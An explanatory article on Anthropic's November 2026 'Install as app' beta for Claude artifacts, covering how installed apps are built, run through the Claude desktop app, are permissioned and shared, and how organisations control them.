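# Claude's "Install as app": making desktop apps without writing code

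## What Anthropic released in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Anthropic released a public beta of "Install as app", a feature of its AI assistant, Claude. When Claude has written a small program in a conversation, the feature gives the program its own icon and window on a Mac or Windows PC, so the user can open it like any other program. The user describes the program in ordinary language and does not have to read or write code.

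### Claude, artifacts and connectors

Claude runs on large language models, which produce text and code in response to written requests. People use it through a web browser, a phone or the Claude desktop app, Anthropic's program for personal computers. A typical small request is for Claude to write a set of Spanish flashcards.

An artifact is a self-contained piece of work that Claude makes in a conversation and shows separately from the chat. It can be a document, a chart, or a working program. *Claude Artifacts*, a UT Dallas help page, gives the example of a countdown timer. The user types a one-line request, and Claude builds a ready-to-use timer in a panel next to the chat.

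A connector lets Claude use another service. Anthropic's *Bring Claude to your desktop* gives two examples, Google Drive and the workplace chat service Slack. Someone who has connected a calendar can ask Claude which meetings they have tomorrow, and Claude answers from the calendar. Some connectors can also take actions. Since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the Microsoft 365 connector can draft and send email and manage calendar events, once an organisation's administrators have agreed to it.

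### How artifacts developed, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic introduced artifacts as a preview on 20 June 2024, alongside a new model. The launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, described a dedicated window beside the conversation where code, text documents and website designs would appear while the user kept working on them with Claude. On 9 July, Anthropic let users make their artifacts public and share links to them. That day, in *9th July 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison described artifacts as interactive tools in HTML and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. Later that summer, Anthropic opened the feature to all users and to phones, VentureBeat reported.

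These early artifacts could run code, but they could not call on Claude while they ran. If Claude had made a set of French flashcards, a user who wanted Italian ones had to go back to the conversation and ask. Anthropic removed that limit in June 2025, when *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* announced artifacts that can send requests to Claude and use the answers. A companion post, *Turn ideas into interactive AI-powered apps*, gave the example of a flashcard app that makes new cards on any topic the person using it picks.

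Under the 2025 update, each person who opens a shared app signs in with their own Claude account, and their use counts against their own subscription. Someone who made a popular quiz could therefore share it with thousands of strangers without paying for their use. The apps could not yet contact other outside services or exchange anything but text with Claude. They also had no lasting storage, so a household budget typed into one would be gone the next time the user opened it.

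Anthropic said that millions of users had made over half a billion artifacts by June 2025. That total includes documents and code snippets as well as working tools, so it is a poor guide to how many people had made software. An update that month gave artifacts their own place in the Claude app's sidebar, which Engadget's *Anthropic makes it easier to create and share Claude's bite-sized Artifact apps* described as a way to find them again later. Amanda Caswell's *You can now build apps with Claude*, published on the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, presented the change as one for casual users, with a headline ending in "no coding, no problem".

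During 2026 Anthropic expanded what an artifact could be. In April it launched Claude Design, for prototypes, slides and one-page documents. In June artifacts reached Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts* described live pages that update for everyone who has them open whenever Claude Code changes them, with a version history for going back to earlier versions. From 16 September users on every plan, including the free one, could ask for a design, a slide deck or a document in any conversation. From 12 November customers on the business plans could invite Claude to a Google Meet video call, where it takes notes and builds documents, whiteboards and slides as people talk.

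AiSeek's *Claude Artifacts Adds Desktop Installation for macOS and Windows* (2026), a digest of other sites' news, reports that Anthropic also added spreadsheets and animations before the November release. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November list neither among the new kinds of artifact. Anthropic probably did add spreadsheets, since "Sheets" is among the templates it excluded from the new feature two weeks later.

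### The announcement and the Tom's Guide report

In *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026), Anthropic explained the release by saying that artifacts had begun as something to share, like a chart or a web page, and had since become tools for everyday work. Its examples were a page that prepares the user for meetings by regularly checking their calendar and email, and a tracker for the orders that must ship that day. Anthropic wrote that a tool someone relies on for work "should open like the rest of your apps" and remind the user when something needs attention.

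An installed app, meaning an artifact that the user has installed with this feature, can still use Claude and the user's connectors. With the user's permission, it can also send notifications or sit in the menu bar on a Mac or the system tray on Windows. Higher permission levels give it more access to the computer, up to the user's files. Anthropic published demonstration apps with the announcement, including an image editor and a file manager.

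Caswell covered the release two days later in Tom's Guide's *Claude just got a major update*. The headline again promised desktop apps with no coding, and the line beneath it said readers could turn their ideas into useful apps "with a single prompt". Caswell invited readers to imagine making a budgeting app, a meal planner or a productivity tool by describing it, then opening it directly from the computer without digging through their chat history. Anthropic had addressed its announcement to office workers and developers, but Caswell's first two examples are for household use, which the feature's published requirements don't rule out.

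The no-coding part of that headline was not new, as Caswell's own article of June 2025 shows. A person could already have asked Claude to make a meal planner and kept it in the sidebar. The November release let people open the app from the computer itself, as Caswell describes, and added notifications and other desktop functions.

A single prompt is enough for simple apps, and the countdown timer in Dallas took only one sentence. For apps with more parts, Anthropic's tutorial *Use artifacts to visualize and create AI apps* describes a longer exchange in which users explain a problem they want to solve, let Claude help them refine it, and have a working prototype after "a few turns." A budgeting app has to fit one household's income, bills and habits, so its owner should expect to go back and forth.

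### What the user does

For example, the owner of a small shop might want an order tracker. The owner tells Claude that orders arrive by email, that some have to ship that day, and that each should disappear from the list once someone has packed it. Claude writes the program and shows it as an artifact beside the chat.

The owner then tries the program. It might list the newest orders first when the shop needs the most urgent ones at the top. The owner says so in the conversation, Claude rewrites the program, and the owner tries it again. This can take a minute or an afternoon. The process is the same for an artifact that is never installed, so the owner doesn't have to decide at the start whether to install the tool.

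Once the tracker works, the owner opens the Share menu and chooses "Install as app". Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Claude Artifacts Install as Real Mac and Windows Desktop Apps*, notes that Anthropic handles the packaging and code signing. Normally a developer has to bundle the program for a particular operating system and attach a digital signature that identifies where it came from, and amateurs often get stuck on these steps. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude macht Artifacts zu Desktop-Apps*, a German guide to the feature, the new icon appears in a "Claude Apps" folder on a Mac and in the Start menu on Windows. Clicking it opens the tracker, which runs through the Claude desktop app and the owner's existing account, so it needs no separate login.

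The owner can still change the program after installing it. If they ask Claude to add a column for the courier's name, Claude edits the artifact and the installed app updates without being reinstalled. Cornelißen points out that the same happens when another person with editing rights makes the change. The owner can also share the tracker with an employee, though Sneddon (2026), in *Claude's desktop app can now make and install apps*, notes that the employee must use Claude and have an account too.

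### Who can use it and what it leaves out

The beta covers all Claude plans, which Foroudian's *Claude install artifacts as apps* lists as Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise. Anthropic described the feature at launch as "rolling out", so some users may have waited longer than others for the menu item to appear. Cornelißen reports that the feature is on by default on Team plans but off on Enterprise plans until an owner of the organisation's account switches it on.

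Installed apps carry no separate charge, but they can use up a plan's allowance. Foroudian writes that each installation counts toward the plan's usage limits. This appears to be a mistake, because Anthropic's announcement says that the limits apply to the requests an app makes to Claude. A timer that makes no requests should therefore use none of the allowance, while a meeting page that asks Claude to summarise the morning's email will use some each time.

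"Install as app" requires version 6.28899.0 or later of the Claude desktop app, which needs macOS 13 or later, or Windows 10 or later, according to Anthropic's *Install Claude Desktop*. The user must be online and signed in to Claude to use the feature, including each time they open an installed app.

Cornelißen, who consulted Anthropic's Help Center on 26 November, and Foroudian, writing four days later, between them give these exclusions:

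- computers that run Linux
- Claude in a web browser, and phones and tablets
- artifacts from templates such as Docs, Slides and Sheets
- older artifacts
- live artifacts from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which carries out longer tasks with the user's files and services
- organisations that have set Claude up for health data under HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy
- "hybrid deployments", a term that usually means systems running partly on a customer's own servers

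The Help Center says "Install as app" is not supported on Linux "at launch," although the Claude desktop app is available there in beta. Sneddon, who writes for a site about the Linux system Ubuntu, took that wording to mean that support might come later. Sneddon noted that other Claude features have reached Linux after a delay, but said support is not guaranteed.

The exclusion of templates rules out much of what Anthropic had added during the year. A slide deck or document from the September update cannot become an app, so the feature is mainly for interactive tools of the kind that artifacts could already be in 2024. The exclusion of older artifacts may disappoint long-standing users more. Cornelißen gives no cut-off date for "older", and anyone whose favourite calculator is too old would presumably have to ask Claude to build it again.

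Under a zero data retention arrangement, Anthropic agrees not to keep a customer's data after processing it. Customers who have this arrangement for Claude Code can switch on the new feature, but Cornelißen, citing the Help Center, reports that the arrangement does not cover installed apps. Cornelißen advises these customers to find out which data would pass through the apps before switching the feature on.

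The feature seems to have changed little since the launch. On 30 November Foroudian still described it as a beta and gave the same minimum version. Anthropic's running list of announcements, *Articles*, has no further entry about it up to 2 December.

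## How an installed app runs on a computer

An installed app is a web page that the Claude desktop app displays in a separate window. Clicking its icon runs a very small program that opens the window but contains none of the page. Federico Viticci, who writes about Apple products on MacStories, described this arrangement in *A Closer Look at Claude’s Mac “Apps”* (2026), published the day after the release. He had Claude build a disk-space analyser called Storage Lens and then examined what Claude had installed.

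### Building Storage Lens

A disk-space analyser shows which files take up the most room on a computer, to help people decide what to delete. Viticci wanted one with a small companion in the menu bar, and asked Claude for the analyser in a single sentence in an ordinary conversation. Viticci requested "a stunning native Liquid Glass UI" and told Claude to install the app in the Dock, the row of app icons on a Mac's screen. Liquid Glass is the translucent style of Apple's own software. Viticci called the prompt "pure vibe coding", which means describing software to an AI and judging the result by using it, without reading the code.

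Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, took a few minutes to produce the first version. It worked, and its icon appeared in the Dock after a short animation. Viticci thought the app "wasn't great" and kept asking for changes. Claude made them all in a single file called index.html, the usual name for a website's main page.

Viticci asked for the installation in the prompt, so users can start it from the conversation as well as from the Share menu.

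Claude did not deliver the "native" part of the request. In *Claude's "Mac App" Artifacts*, the Mac developer Michael Tsai (2026) quotes Viticci's finding that the Liquid Glass was "faked with CSS", the language that sets the look of web pages. In a native app, one written with Apple's own tools, macOS draws the glass effect. For Storage Lens, Claude wrote CSS that imitates it. If Apple changes the effect in a later version of macOS, Storage Lens will probably keep its old look until someone asks Claude to update it.

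### What is in the bundle

Viticci then asked Claude Code to explain how the app worked. The details below are from his report of that explanation, so they rely on one Anthropic product inspecting another's output. A programmer could check the file sizes in a few minutes. The rest of the explanation is consistent with Viticci's own observation that these apps work only while the Claude desktop app is running.

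A Mac app is really a folder, called a bundle, that macOS displays as a single icon. The bundle for Storage Lens takes up about 900 KB, less than many phone photos. Claude Code found three things in it:

- a 51 KB launcher in Objective-C, a long-established programming language for Macs
- an 80 KB helper for notifications, which runs only if a signed copy of the Claude desktop app has started it
- an icon

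The launcher and the helper add up to 131 KB, so the icon probably takes up most of the rest. Mac icon files often hold the same picture at several sizes.

The charts, buttons and instructions for measuring folders are in the artifact, which is stored outside the bundle. The bundle has no web code, so if Viticci copied it to a computer without Claude, the icon would be there but clicking it would not open the analyser.

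Claude puts the bundle in the "Claude Apps" folder, inside the user's personal Applications folder. Spotlight, the Mac's search tool, can find it there like any other app.

### Electron, native apps and browser tabs

Electron is a framework for building desktop programs from web pages. It includes a copy of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. A company that already has a website can use Electron to offer a similar program for Mac, Windows and Linux without writing it separately for each. Slack and Anthropic's Claude desktop app both use Electron.

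The main drawback of an ordinary Electron program is its size, because it includes its own browser. Windows Latest's *Claude app for Windows* (2024) criticised Anthropic for this. Claude's Windows app could take up more than 200 MB after some use, although at the time it did little more than load Claude's website. Microsoft's Copilot app, also a wrapper around a web page, took up less than 1 MB.

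Installed apps avoid using most of this disk space by sharing the copy of Electron that the Claude desktop app already has. Ten apps the size of Storage Lens would take up about 9 MB, compared with 2 GB for ten separate Electron programs each as large as Claude's Windows app was in 2024. Each open window still needs memory for its page.

| | Native Mac app | Page in a browser tab | Installed app |
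| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What draws the contents | macOS | The user's browser | Claude's copy of Chromium |
| Where the code is | In the bundle | On a website | In the artifact |
| Icon and window | Its own | The browser's | Its own |
| Access to the computer | What macOS and the user allow | Very limited | As in a browser, unless the user allows more |
| Needs the Claude desktop app | No | No | Yes |

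Viticci compares the feature with Glaze, a product from the software company Raycast. Glaze also makes apps out of web pages, but it displays them with macOS's built-in browser component, inside a shell written in Apple's Swift language. Glaze apps can now also include native Swift code, and Viticci expects Anthropic to add something similar.

Viticci disliked the result as a piece of Mac design, calling it a "hodgepodge of web technologies, disk permissions, and HTML UI". Jason Snell, in Six Colors' *Claude now lets you vibe code HTML Mac “apps”* (2026), agreed that the feature is full of limitations and "clever hacks", but expected such tools to keep improving. Someone who only wants to find the largest files on a disk may not mind how the window is drawn, and is more likely to notice that the app will not open without an internet connection.

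### From the click to the window

When Viticci clicks the Storage Lens icon, the Mac goes through these steps, according to Claude Code's inspection:

1. macOS starts the launcher, as it would for any app. The launcher uses only two of Apple's basic software libraries and contains no browser, so it cannot show a web page by itself.
2. The launcher looks for the Claude desktop app in the Mac's main Applications folder.
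3. The launcher loads Claude's copy of Electron. Claude Code calls the mechanism an "app shim", a shim being a thin piece of software that connects two others. From this point the running program is, in Claude Code's words, "a Claude process in disguise".
4. Electron opens a window and loads the artifact, and Chromium draws the page and runs its code.

Since the bundle has no web code, the page in the last step must come from outside it. Anthropic's announcement does not identify the source, but it is probably Anthropic's own servers. According to technical documentation that predates the release, Anthropic keeps artifacts made with Claude Code on its servers and loads each one from a web address separate from the main Claude site, so that the page's code cannot interfere with the site. If installed apps work the same way, that would explain why the user has to be online to open even a simple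 timer. It is unclear whether the Claude desktop app also keeps a copy of the page on the computer.

The page itself is one HTML file. Claude Code reported that Storage Lens uses no outside frameworks, such as React, a popular set of ready-made code for building web pages. This is common for small AI-written tools. In *Useful patterns for building HTML tools*, Willison recommends putting everything in a single file because it is easy to host and a user can copy it straight out of the AI's reply. Willison also advises against React and anything else with a "build step", a stage where other programs convert the code before a browser can run it. Without that stage, Storage Lens is ready to run again as soon as Claude changes a line.

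An artifact made with Claude Code also has no backend, meaning no program of its own that keeps running on a server. It can fetch new information when it opens and at intervals while it stays open. If installed apps have the same limit, the shop owner's order tracker could not check for late orders overnight with the computer off. To send a reminder at 4 p.m., it would have to be running then, perhaps in the menu bar.

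### How requests pass through Claude

A web page cannot normally look through the files on a disk. In an Electron program, the page usually sends a message to the program's main process, which has wider access to the computer. The main process does the work and sends back the result. Viticci reports that the Claude desktop app handles every action of an installed app this way, including actions that need Full Disk Access, the Apple setting that lets a program read protected files.

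To get the size of the Documents folder, for example, the Storage Lens page sends a request to the Claude desktop app. The app checks that the user has given Storage Lens permission, reads the folder and returns the figures, which the page draws as a chart. macOS identifies Claude, rather than Storage Lens, as the program reading the folder. Tsai criticises this arrangement on security grounds.

The app probably doesn't use the AI model to add up file sizes. Claude wrote the instructions for this when it made the app, and the computer can follow them without running the model again.

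An app's requests to the model go to Anthropic's servers under the user's own account. If Viticci added a button that explains what an unfamiliar folder is for, the page would send the folder's name to the servers and the model's answer would come back to the window. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, a help page from before the release, explains that a new artifact must ask for permission before it first uses Claude. Its creator does not need an API key, the secret code an AI company usually uses to identify programmers and bill them for their programs' requests.

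Connectors work through the user's account too. Anthropic's technical documentation describes the process for artifacts made with Claude Code. When Claude publishes the page, it lists the only connectors the page can use. Each person who opens the page then has to approve the access. If the order tracker needs the latest emails, Claude's website fetches them through that person's own email connection and passes them to the page, which never receives a password.

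The shop owner might be surprised that an employee who opens the shared tracker would see orders from the employee's own mailbox, which may contain none. To show everyone the same list, the tracker would have to save the orders in shared storage, or the shop would have to give employees access to a common mailbox.

According to the help page, an artifact cannot use any connector function that needs the user's approval for each action. If the owner has told Claude to ask before sending any email, the tracker cannot send one. Connectors in artifacts also require a paid plan, according to the same page. "Install as app" is available on the free plan, so a free user could install the order tracker, but it could not read the orders unless Anthropic changed the rule in November.

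A page with a connector may also briefly show old information when it is reopened. The browser saves the last results, displays them immediately, and replaces them once new ones arrive. Someone packing parcels from a list on the page should wait for it to refresh.

### What uses up the plan's allowance

Every request to the model uses computing power on Anthropic's servers, whether a user types it into a chat or an app sends it, so both count toward the plan's limits. An installed app uses the account signed in to the Claude desktop app, so Anthropic can tell whose allowance to reduce even when several people share the installed app.

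Making an app also uses the allowance. Anthropic notes in its technical documentation that writing an artifact counts like any other response, and that elaborate styling and embedded pictures increase the usage. Viticci's repeated corrections to Storage Lens therefore used some of the allowance. Scanning the disk every morning should use none, as long as the app does not send its findings to the model.

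An app's designer decides how often it calls the model. A page that summarises the user's calendar once each morning makes one request a day, while one that does so every hour from nine to five makes eight or nine. A single click can also trigger several requests. When Anthropic first let artifacts call Claude, the early uses it listed included "agent workflows", which string together multiple calls to complete a larger task. People on small plans could save some of their allowance by asking Claude to build an app that calls the model only when they press a button.

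### Automatic updates

An edit to Storage Lens changes only the artifact. The window shows the new page, and the launcher, helper and icon can stay as they are, but the user has to renew any permissions after the edit. With ordinary desktop software, each user's computer has to download and install a new version.

The owner of an artifact made with Claude Code can choose which of its versions other people see. With this choice, the shop's owner could try a new layout while employees kept using the old one. Anthropic's announcement does not mention whether installed apps have this choice, or whether an open window changes while someone is typing in it.

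On the business plans, several people can edit the same artifact. If one of them tries to publish changes based on an out-of-date copy, Claude Code rejects the changes, and Claude combines them with the newer version before trying again. This prevents one employee from accidentally erasing another's work, but a bad edit would still reach every user of the app.

The Claude desktop app is updated separately. According to Anthropic, updates come through the "Stable" channel by default, after more testing. Users who choose "Latest" get a new version about once a day, with a greater risk of faults. Because installed apps share Claude's copy of Electron, an update that fixes a fault in Electron should fix it for all of them, though a faulty update could also affect them all.

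### Where an app keeps its data

Storage Lens may have little to save, because it can measure the disk again each time it opens, but a household budget app needs to keep what its owner has typed in. Artifacts could not save information between sessions when Anthropic first let them call Claude in June 2025, but they now can on paid plans.

The help page describes two kinds of storage: personal storage, which keeps each user's data private, and shared storage, which gives everyone the same data, such as the scores in a game. The artifact's builder decides which kind to use for which data, and Anthropic advises users to check before they enter anything sensitive. A couple who ask Claude for a budgeting app should therefore say whether they want a shared budget or separate ones.

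By default, an artifact can hold 100 MB of data or 25,000 records, whichever limit it reaches first. A shop that saves 50 orders a day, one record each, would reach 25,000 records after 500 days and then have to remove old orders. An artifact can also accept uploaded files of up to 20 MB each and 1 GB in total.

These figures apply to current artifacts. Anthropic calls any artifact made in a chat before 16 September 2026 a "legacy artifact", which can store only text, up to 20 MB. These are probably the "older" artifacts that users cannot install as apps.

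Anthropic wrote these rules for artifacts in general, before it released "Install as app". They probably apply to installed apps too, since an installed app is still an artifact. Shared storage has to be on a server, because people on different computers see the same data. An app with permission to change files could also save its data on the user's disk, where the data would remain after the app closed.

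The help page excludes the free plan from artifact storage, and Anthropic's announcement does not say whether an installed app can save data another way. Before relying on a budgeting app, a free user could enter one expense, close the app completely and reopen it to see whether the expense is still there.

Dragging Storage Lens to the Mac's Bin should delete only the bundle. The artifact would remain in the user's Claude account, presumably with any data in its storage. Someone who wants to get rid of a budget for good should delete the artifact as well.

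### The Windows version

Viticci tested the feature on a Mac, and some of Claude Code's findings cannot apply to Windows. The launcher and the notification helper depend on software that exists only on Apple's systems, so Anthropic must have written different ones for Windows.

Installed apps probably run in much the same way on Windows as on a Mac. Windows Latest found in 2024 that Claude's Windows app used Electron with its own copy of Chromium. Installed apps could share that copy, as they do on a Mac. Anthropic also lists the same requirements for both systems, including the Claude desktop app and an internet connection. But neither its announcement nor Cornelißen's guide describes the files that Claude installs on a Windows PC, and their size could differ from the 900 KB that Viticci found.

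## What an installed app is allowed to do

A newly installed app can do only what a web page can do in a browser. The user has to agree before it can send notifications, float above other windows or access the user's files. Anthropic sorts these functions into permission levels and has rules about who can grant a permission and how long it lasts. Businesses and schools have extra limits.

### The three levels

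The lowest level, which Anthropic calls "default", needs no permission. A page in a browser can do sums, draw charts, play sounds and open a file the user picks, but it can't look through the disk by itself. That is enough for a calculator or a set of flashcards, and may be enough for a picture editor if the user opens and saves each picture by hand.

An app at this level has no access to the disk, but it can still write to connected services, so it might move a meeting in Google Calendar. Claude asks about this separately. According to Anthropic's help page on artifacts, the first time an artifact needs a connected service, Claude shows which services and tools it will use, and the user can turn off individual tools. Someone could let a meeting page read their calendar but turn off the tool that adds events.

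The middle level, app permissions, covers common desktop functions that the Claude desktop app carries out for the installed app:

- sending notifications
- adding an icon to the menu bar or system tray
- responding to global shortcuts, which are key combinations that work while the user is in another program
- keeping a window on top of all the others

An app with permission to stay on top can also read the position of the mouse pointer on every screen, according to InternetUA's *Claude запускає власні програми на Mac і Windows* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on Anthropic's Help Center. An on-screen ruler would need this, but someone using a floating clock might not expect it. The position does not reveal what is under the pointer.

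For each function, Claude shows a request with the choices "Allow" and "Don't allow". Cornelißen notes that an app has to request each permission separately, so a user can allow its notifications but refuse it a shortcut.

An app with full computer access, the highest level, can run other programs and read, change or delete files without asking each time. Some of Anthropic's demonstration apps would be of little use without it. Sift, for example, tidies folders by rules the user sets. If it had to ask before moving each of 300 downloads, it would save the user little work. Tern is a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer, so it needs to run programs.

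Anthropic's description has no permission level for apps that only need to read files. The level that lets an app read the disk by itself also lets it delete files. Anyone who installs a disk-space analyser such as Viticci's Storage Lens therefore has to trust it with permission to delete files, although it only needs to measure folders. On a Mac, Apple's Full Disk Access setting also controls access to protected files.

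### How long a permission lasts

A permission covers only the current version of an app. Anthropic explains that Claude asks again after every update, including the user's own edits. Without this rule, another person with editing rights could change a harmless app after the user had approved it, and the new version could delete files without asking.

The rule applies to small changes too. If the user asks Claude for a larger font, they have to grant the app's permissions again, just as they would after a change that lets it erase folders. Viticci went back to Claude with one correction after another, and a person who works that way will see the same request many times in an afternoon. Finishing the layout before granting the permissions would be easier.

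People using a shared app may find the requests more puzzling, because they did not make the edit. If the owner of an installed app can keep other people on an earlier version, as is possible with artifacts made with Claude Code, employees could get a week of changes in one update, with one round of requests.

With connectors, however, the user's choice of tools carries over to later uses of the same artifact, and Anthropic's help page doesn't mention a new approval after an edit.

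The version rule also has a gap, which Anthropic acknowledges. Some apps load part of their code from another website each time they open. For instance, a budgeting app might draw its charts with code from another company's site. If that company changes the code, the artifact's version stays the same, so Claude does not ask again. In an app with full access, the new code could reach the user's files. Users can avoid this by asking Claude to keep all the code inside the artifact, as it did with Storage Lens.

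### Which apps can have full access

Users can give full access only to apps they made themselves or, on Team and Enterprise plans, to apps from their own organisation. InternetUA reports that on the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, everyone else counts as an outsider, so a friend's app usually cannot get full access. This seems to apply within families too, so if a couple have separate Pro accounts, neither could give full access to an app the other made.

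An app counts as the user's own even though Claude wrote the code and the user may never have looked at it. A Pro user can invite a friend to edit an artifact, but Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether the artifact still counts as the Pro user's own afterwards. According to InternetUA, Anthropic advises giving an app full access only if you trust everyone who wrote its code.

Anthropic does not review apps before people install them. The digital signature it attaches to each app does not mean that anyone has read the code.

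### Sharing an app

The rules for sharing come from Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, a help page that predates "Install as app" but probably applies to installed apps too.

Every artifact starts private. On the Pro and Max plans, its owner can share it with anyone who has the link or invite specific people by email. On Team and Enterprise plans, the owner can also share it with individual colleagues or the whole organisation. For the free plan, the page describes only how to publish legacy artifacts, which users probably cannot install, so free users may be able to install an app but not share it.

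The owner decides whether each invited person can edit the artifact or only view it. An artifact can have up to 50 invited people from outside the organisation, and an invitation expires after 30 days if nobody accepts it.

The strictest limits are on artifacts that use Claude or connectors:

- The owner cannot share them with "Anyone with the link".
- The owner can invite outsiders by email, but the parts that use Claude or connectors will not work for them.

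This is narrower than what Anthropic announced in June 2025, when someone could share a Claude-powered quiz with thousands of strangers. It also affects the shop owner's order tracker, which reads orders from email. If the owner and an employee have separate Pro plans, the employee can open the tracker, but the email part won't work unless they are on the same Team plan.

Artifacts that connect to other websites have a different limit, as their owners cannot invite people to them by email.

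Anthropic tells users to open shared artifacts only from people they trust, and to treat someone else's artifact like "a file from an unknown sender".

### Withdrawing permission

According to InternetUA, a Mac user can withdraw a permission by clicking the app's name in the menu bar and opening "Permissions". On Windows, the user finds the same item by right-clicking the title bar of the app's window. Turning off full access stops any programs the app has started, InternetUA reports, but it does not reverse changes to files. If the app has renamed 500 photos, they keep their new names. The user also cannot recall anything the app has already sent to another service.

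Anyone planning to give an app full access could therefore make a backup first. They could also ask Claude to write the app so that it moves files to the Bin instead of erasing them.

The owner of a shared app can also remove other people's access to it. They lose access to the artifact right away, but if the app is already running on their computer, its processes can take up to 20 minutes to stop.

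On the Pro and Max plans, Anthropic notes that people invited by email keep their access after the owner changes the sharing setting to "Only you", so the owner has to remove them one by one. On Team and Enterprise plans, closing the artifact to outsiders removes them all.

### An invented example: Maria's timer

Maria asks Claude for a timer to divide her working day into sessions and installs it as an app. The timer counts down in its window and plays a sound at the end. Claude does not ask her for any permission, because a web page can also do both of these things.

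Maria often misses the timer's sound when her headphones are off, so she asks Claude to add notifications. The timer needs permission to show them, so Claude asks for it. Maria clicks "Allow", and a message appears on her screen when the next session ends.

The next day Maria asks for bigger numbers. Claude edits the artifact, and the installed timer updates by itself. Because this is a new version, Claude asks her again whether to allow notifications, even though they work as before. If she clicks "Don't allow" by mistake, the timer should still count down, but without the message at the end. She can change this under "Permissions".

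Maria then sends the timer to her friend Jonas, who has a free plan. The timer does not use Claude or any connector, so she can send him a link. Jonas needs a Claude account and the Claude desktop app to install it. Maria's permission applies to her own computer, so Jonas has to decide whether he wants notifications. When Maria edits the timer again, Jonas gets the new version too and has to renew his permission.

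Finally, Maria asks for the timer to delete old files from her Downloads folder at the end of each day. This needs full computer access. Maria can grant that access because she made the timer, which then deletes files without her confirmation. Jonas receives the same update, but he can't give the timer full access because Maria is an outsider to him, so it doesn't delete his files. Whether the rest of the timer still works for him depends on how Claude wrote it.

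Jonas could describe the same timer to Claude and get his own version. As its maker, he could give it full access, even if its code were almost identical to Maria's.

If Maria and Jonas worked for the same company and used its Team plan, Jonas could give Maria's timer full access directly, provided the company allowed it. If Maria later turned full access off, the timer would stop deleting files, but she would not get back the files it had already deleted.

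### Controls for organisations

Companies on Team and Enterprise plans can decide how much of this their employees may use. Anthropic lets administrators turn app permissions and full access on or off for the whole organisation. The starting settings depend on the type of customer:

| Customer | "Install as app" | Full computer access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free, Pro, Max and Ultra | Available | For the user's own apps |
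| Team | On by default | Off by default |
| Enterprise | Off by default | Unavailable until the feature is on |
| Claude for Teachers and K-12 schools | Apparently available | Not available |
| Organisations set up for HIPAA | Not available | Not available |

Cornelißen writes that full access is off by default on the Team plan, while InternetUA writes that only an administrator can grant it. Both cite Anthropic's Help Center and are probably describing the same rule, under which an administrator has to switch full access on for the organisation and each employee then decides which apps get it. InternetUA's wording could also mean that an administrator approves every app, but Anthropic's announcement describes an organisation-wide setting and does not mention approval of individual apps.

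On Enterprise plans, an organisation owner turns the feature on under "Artifacts" in the organisation's settings. Cornelißen does not say whether full access is then on by default, so the owner should check this before telling employees that the feature is ready.

Companies can also control the feature through device policies, which are rules an IT department applies to the computers it manages. If a device policy and the organisation's settings conflict, the stricter one applies. For example, a company could allow full access in general but block it on its payroll staff's laptops.

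Other settings affect what employees can share and connect:

- Links for people outside the organisation work only if an account owner has turned on "External sharing" or has allowed that particular artifact.
- Email invitations to outsiders have a separate setting, which is on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans.
- An account owner can stop artifacts from using connectors throughout the organisation.

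Employees of a company on a Team plan can, by default, invite outsiders to their artifacts. The company can turn this off, or remove outside access to a single artifact.

Cornelißen is more concerned about use within teams. Any employee can make an app that reads calendars and email, then share it with colleagues, and soon the company depends on many small tools that nobody has a list of. Cornelißen recommends a short set of team rules on who may share apps and which connectors they may use, with full access left off. For a first try, Cornelißen suggests an app that needs few permissions, such as a menu bar timer.

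### Data retention, health care and schools

Cornelißen reports that customers with zero data retention for Claude Code can use installed apps once an account owner has switched on both artifacts and "Install as app", but that zero data retention does not cover the apps. A law firm could therefore have Claude Code work on confidential files under zero data retention, then lose that protection if an employee entered details from the same files into an installed app.

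The arrangement could hardly cover an app with shared storage, which has to keep its records on a server.

Most users' Cowork artifacts have worked like any other artifact since 19 August 2026. But according to Anthropic, organisations that have zero data retention, manage their own encryption keys or have a set-up for health data still get the earlier kind, called live artifacts. Live artifacts cannot become installed apps. If one of these organisations is allowed to use "Install as app" at all, its employees would have to make the app outside Cowork.

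Organisations with a HIPAA set-up cannot use "Install as app", even for a timer that never handles patient records. Foroudian describes them as "not yet supported", which suggests that Anthropic may support them later.

Full access is not available in Claude for Teachers or to K-12 organisations (schools from kindergarten to the end of high school). Cornelißen mentions no ban on the lower levels of access, so a teacher could probably install a classroom timer that sends notifications, but not an app that sorts the homework files on a laptop.

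## The view that people who do not program can now make their own software

Supporters of "Install as app" see it as a way for ordinary people to make the software they need at home and at work. The main doubt is whether a program stays reliable when its owner cannot read the code. Since 2025, researchers have studied people who build software with AI and measured how well AI models build whole programs from a written description.

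### The supporters' case

In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that artifacts "turn anyone into an app creator". In November 2026 it also argued that a tool people rely on should open like any other app. Otherwise they may stop using it. Someone who has to search last month's conversations for a tip calculator will probably calculate the tip on their phone instead.

Supporters also argue that a tool made for one person can fit that person better. Anthropic gives the example of a small business owner who needs to track stock, describes how the business works, and gets a tool that suits it. Stock-keeping software sold to thousands of shops has to handle barcodes, several warehouses and many kinds of tax, while a florist may only want to know which flowers have to sell by Friday.

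The budgeting app and meal planner in Tom's Guide are household examples of this. An off-the-shelf meal planner is unlikely to suit a family in which one child can't eat nuts and one parent works late on Tuesdays, but the family could tell Claude both facts in a sentence when asking for an app.

Some people were making their own utilities before they could install them this way. In *Claude redefined my bond with Macs*, Sarwar (2026) reported building more apps and utilities in two weeks than Sarwar had downloaded in months. Sarwar writes about technology for Digital Trends and is probably more comfortable with computers than most of the site's readers. The comparison also counts every app Sarwar built, including any abandoned a week later.

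Even Viticci, who disliked the design of these apps, called the feature "a nicely packaged system for users to make whatever app they want".

### Software for one household

People argued for very small software before AI could write it. In 2004 the writer Clay Shirky published *Situated Software*, an essay about programs that students at New York University had written for their classmates. These programs had to work for only a few dozen people who knew each other, while commercial web software had to work for huge numbers of strangers, so the students could leave out much of what makes software slow and expensive to write.

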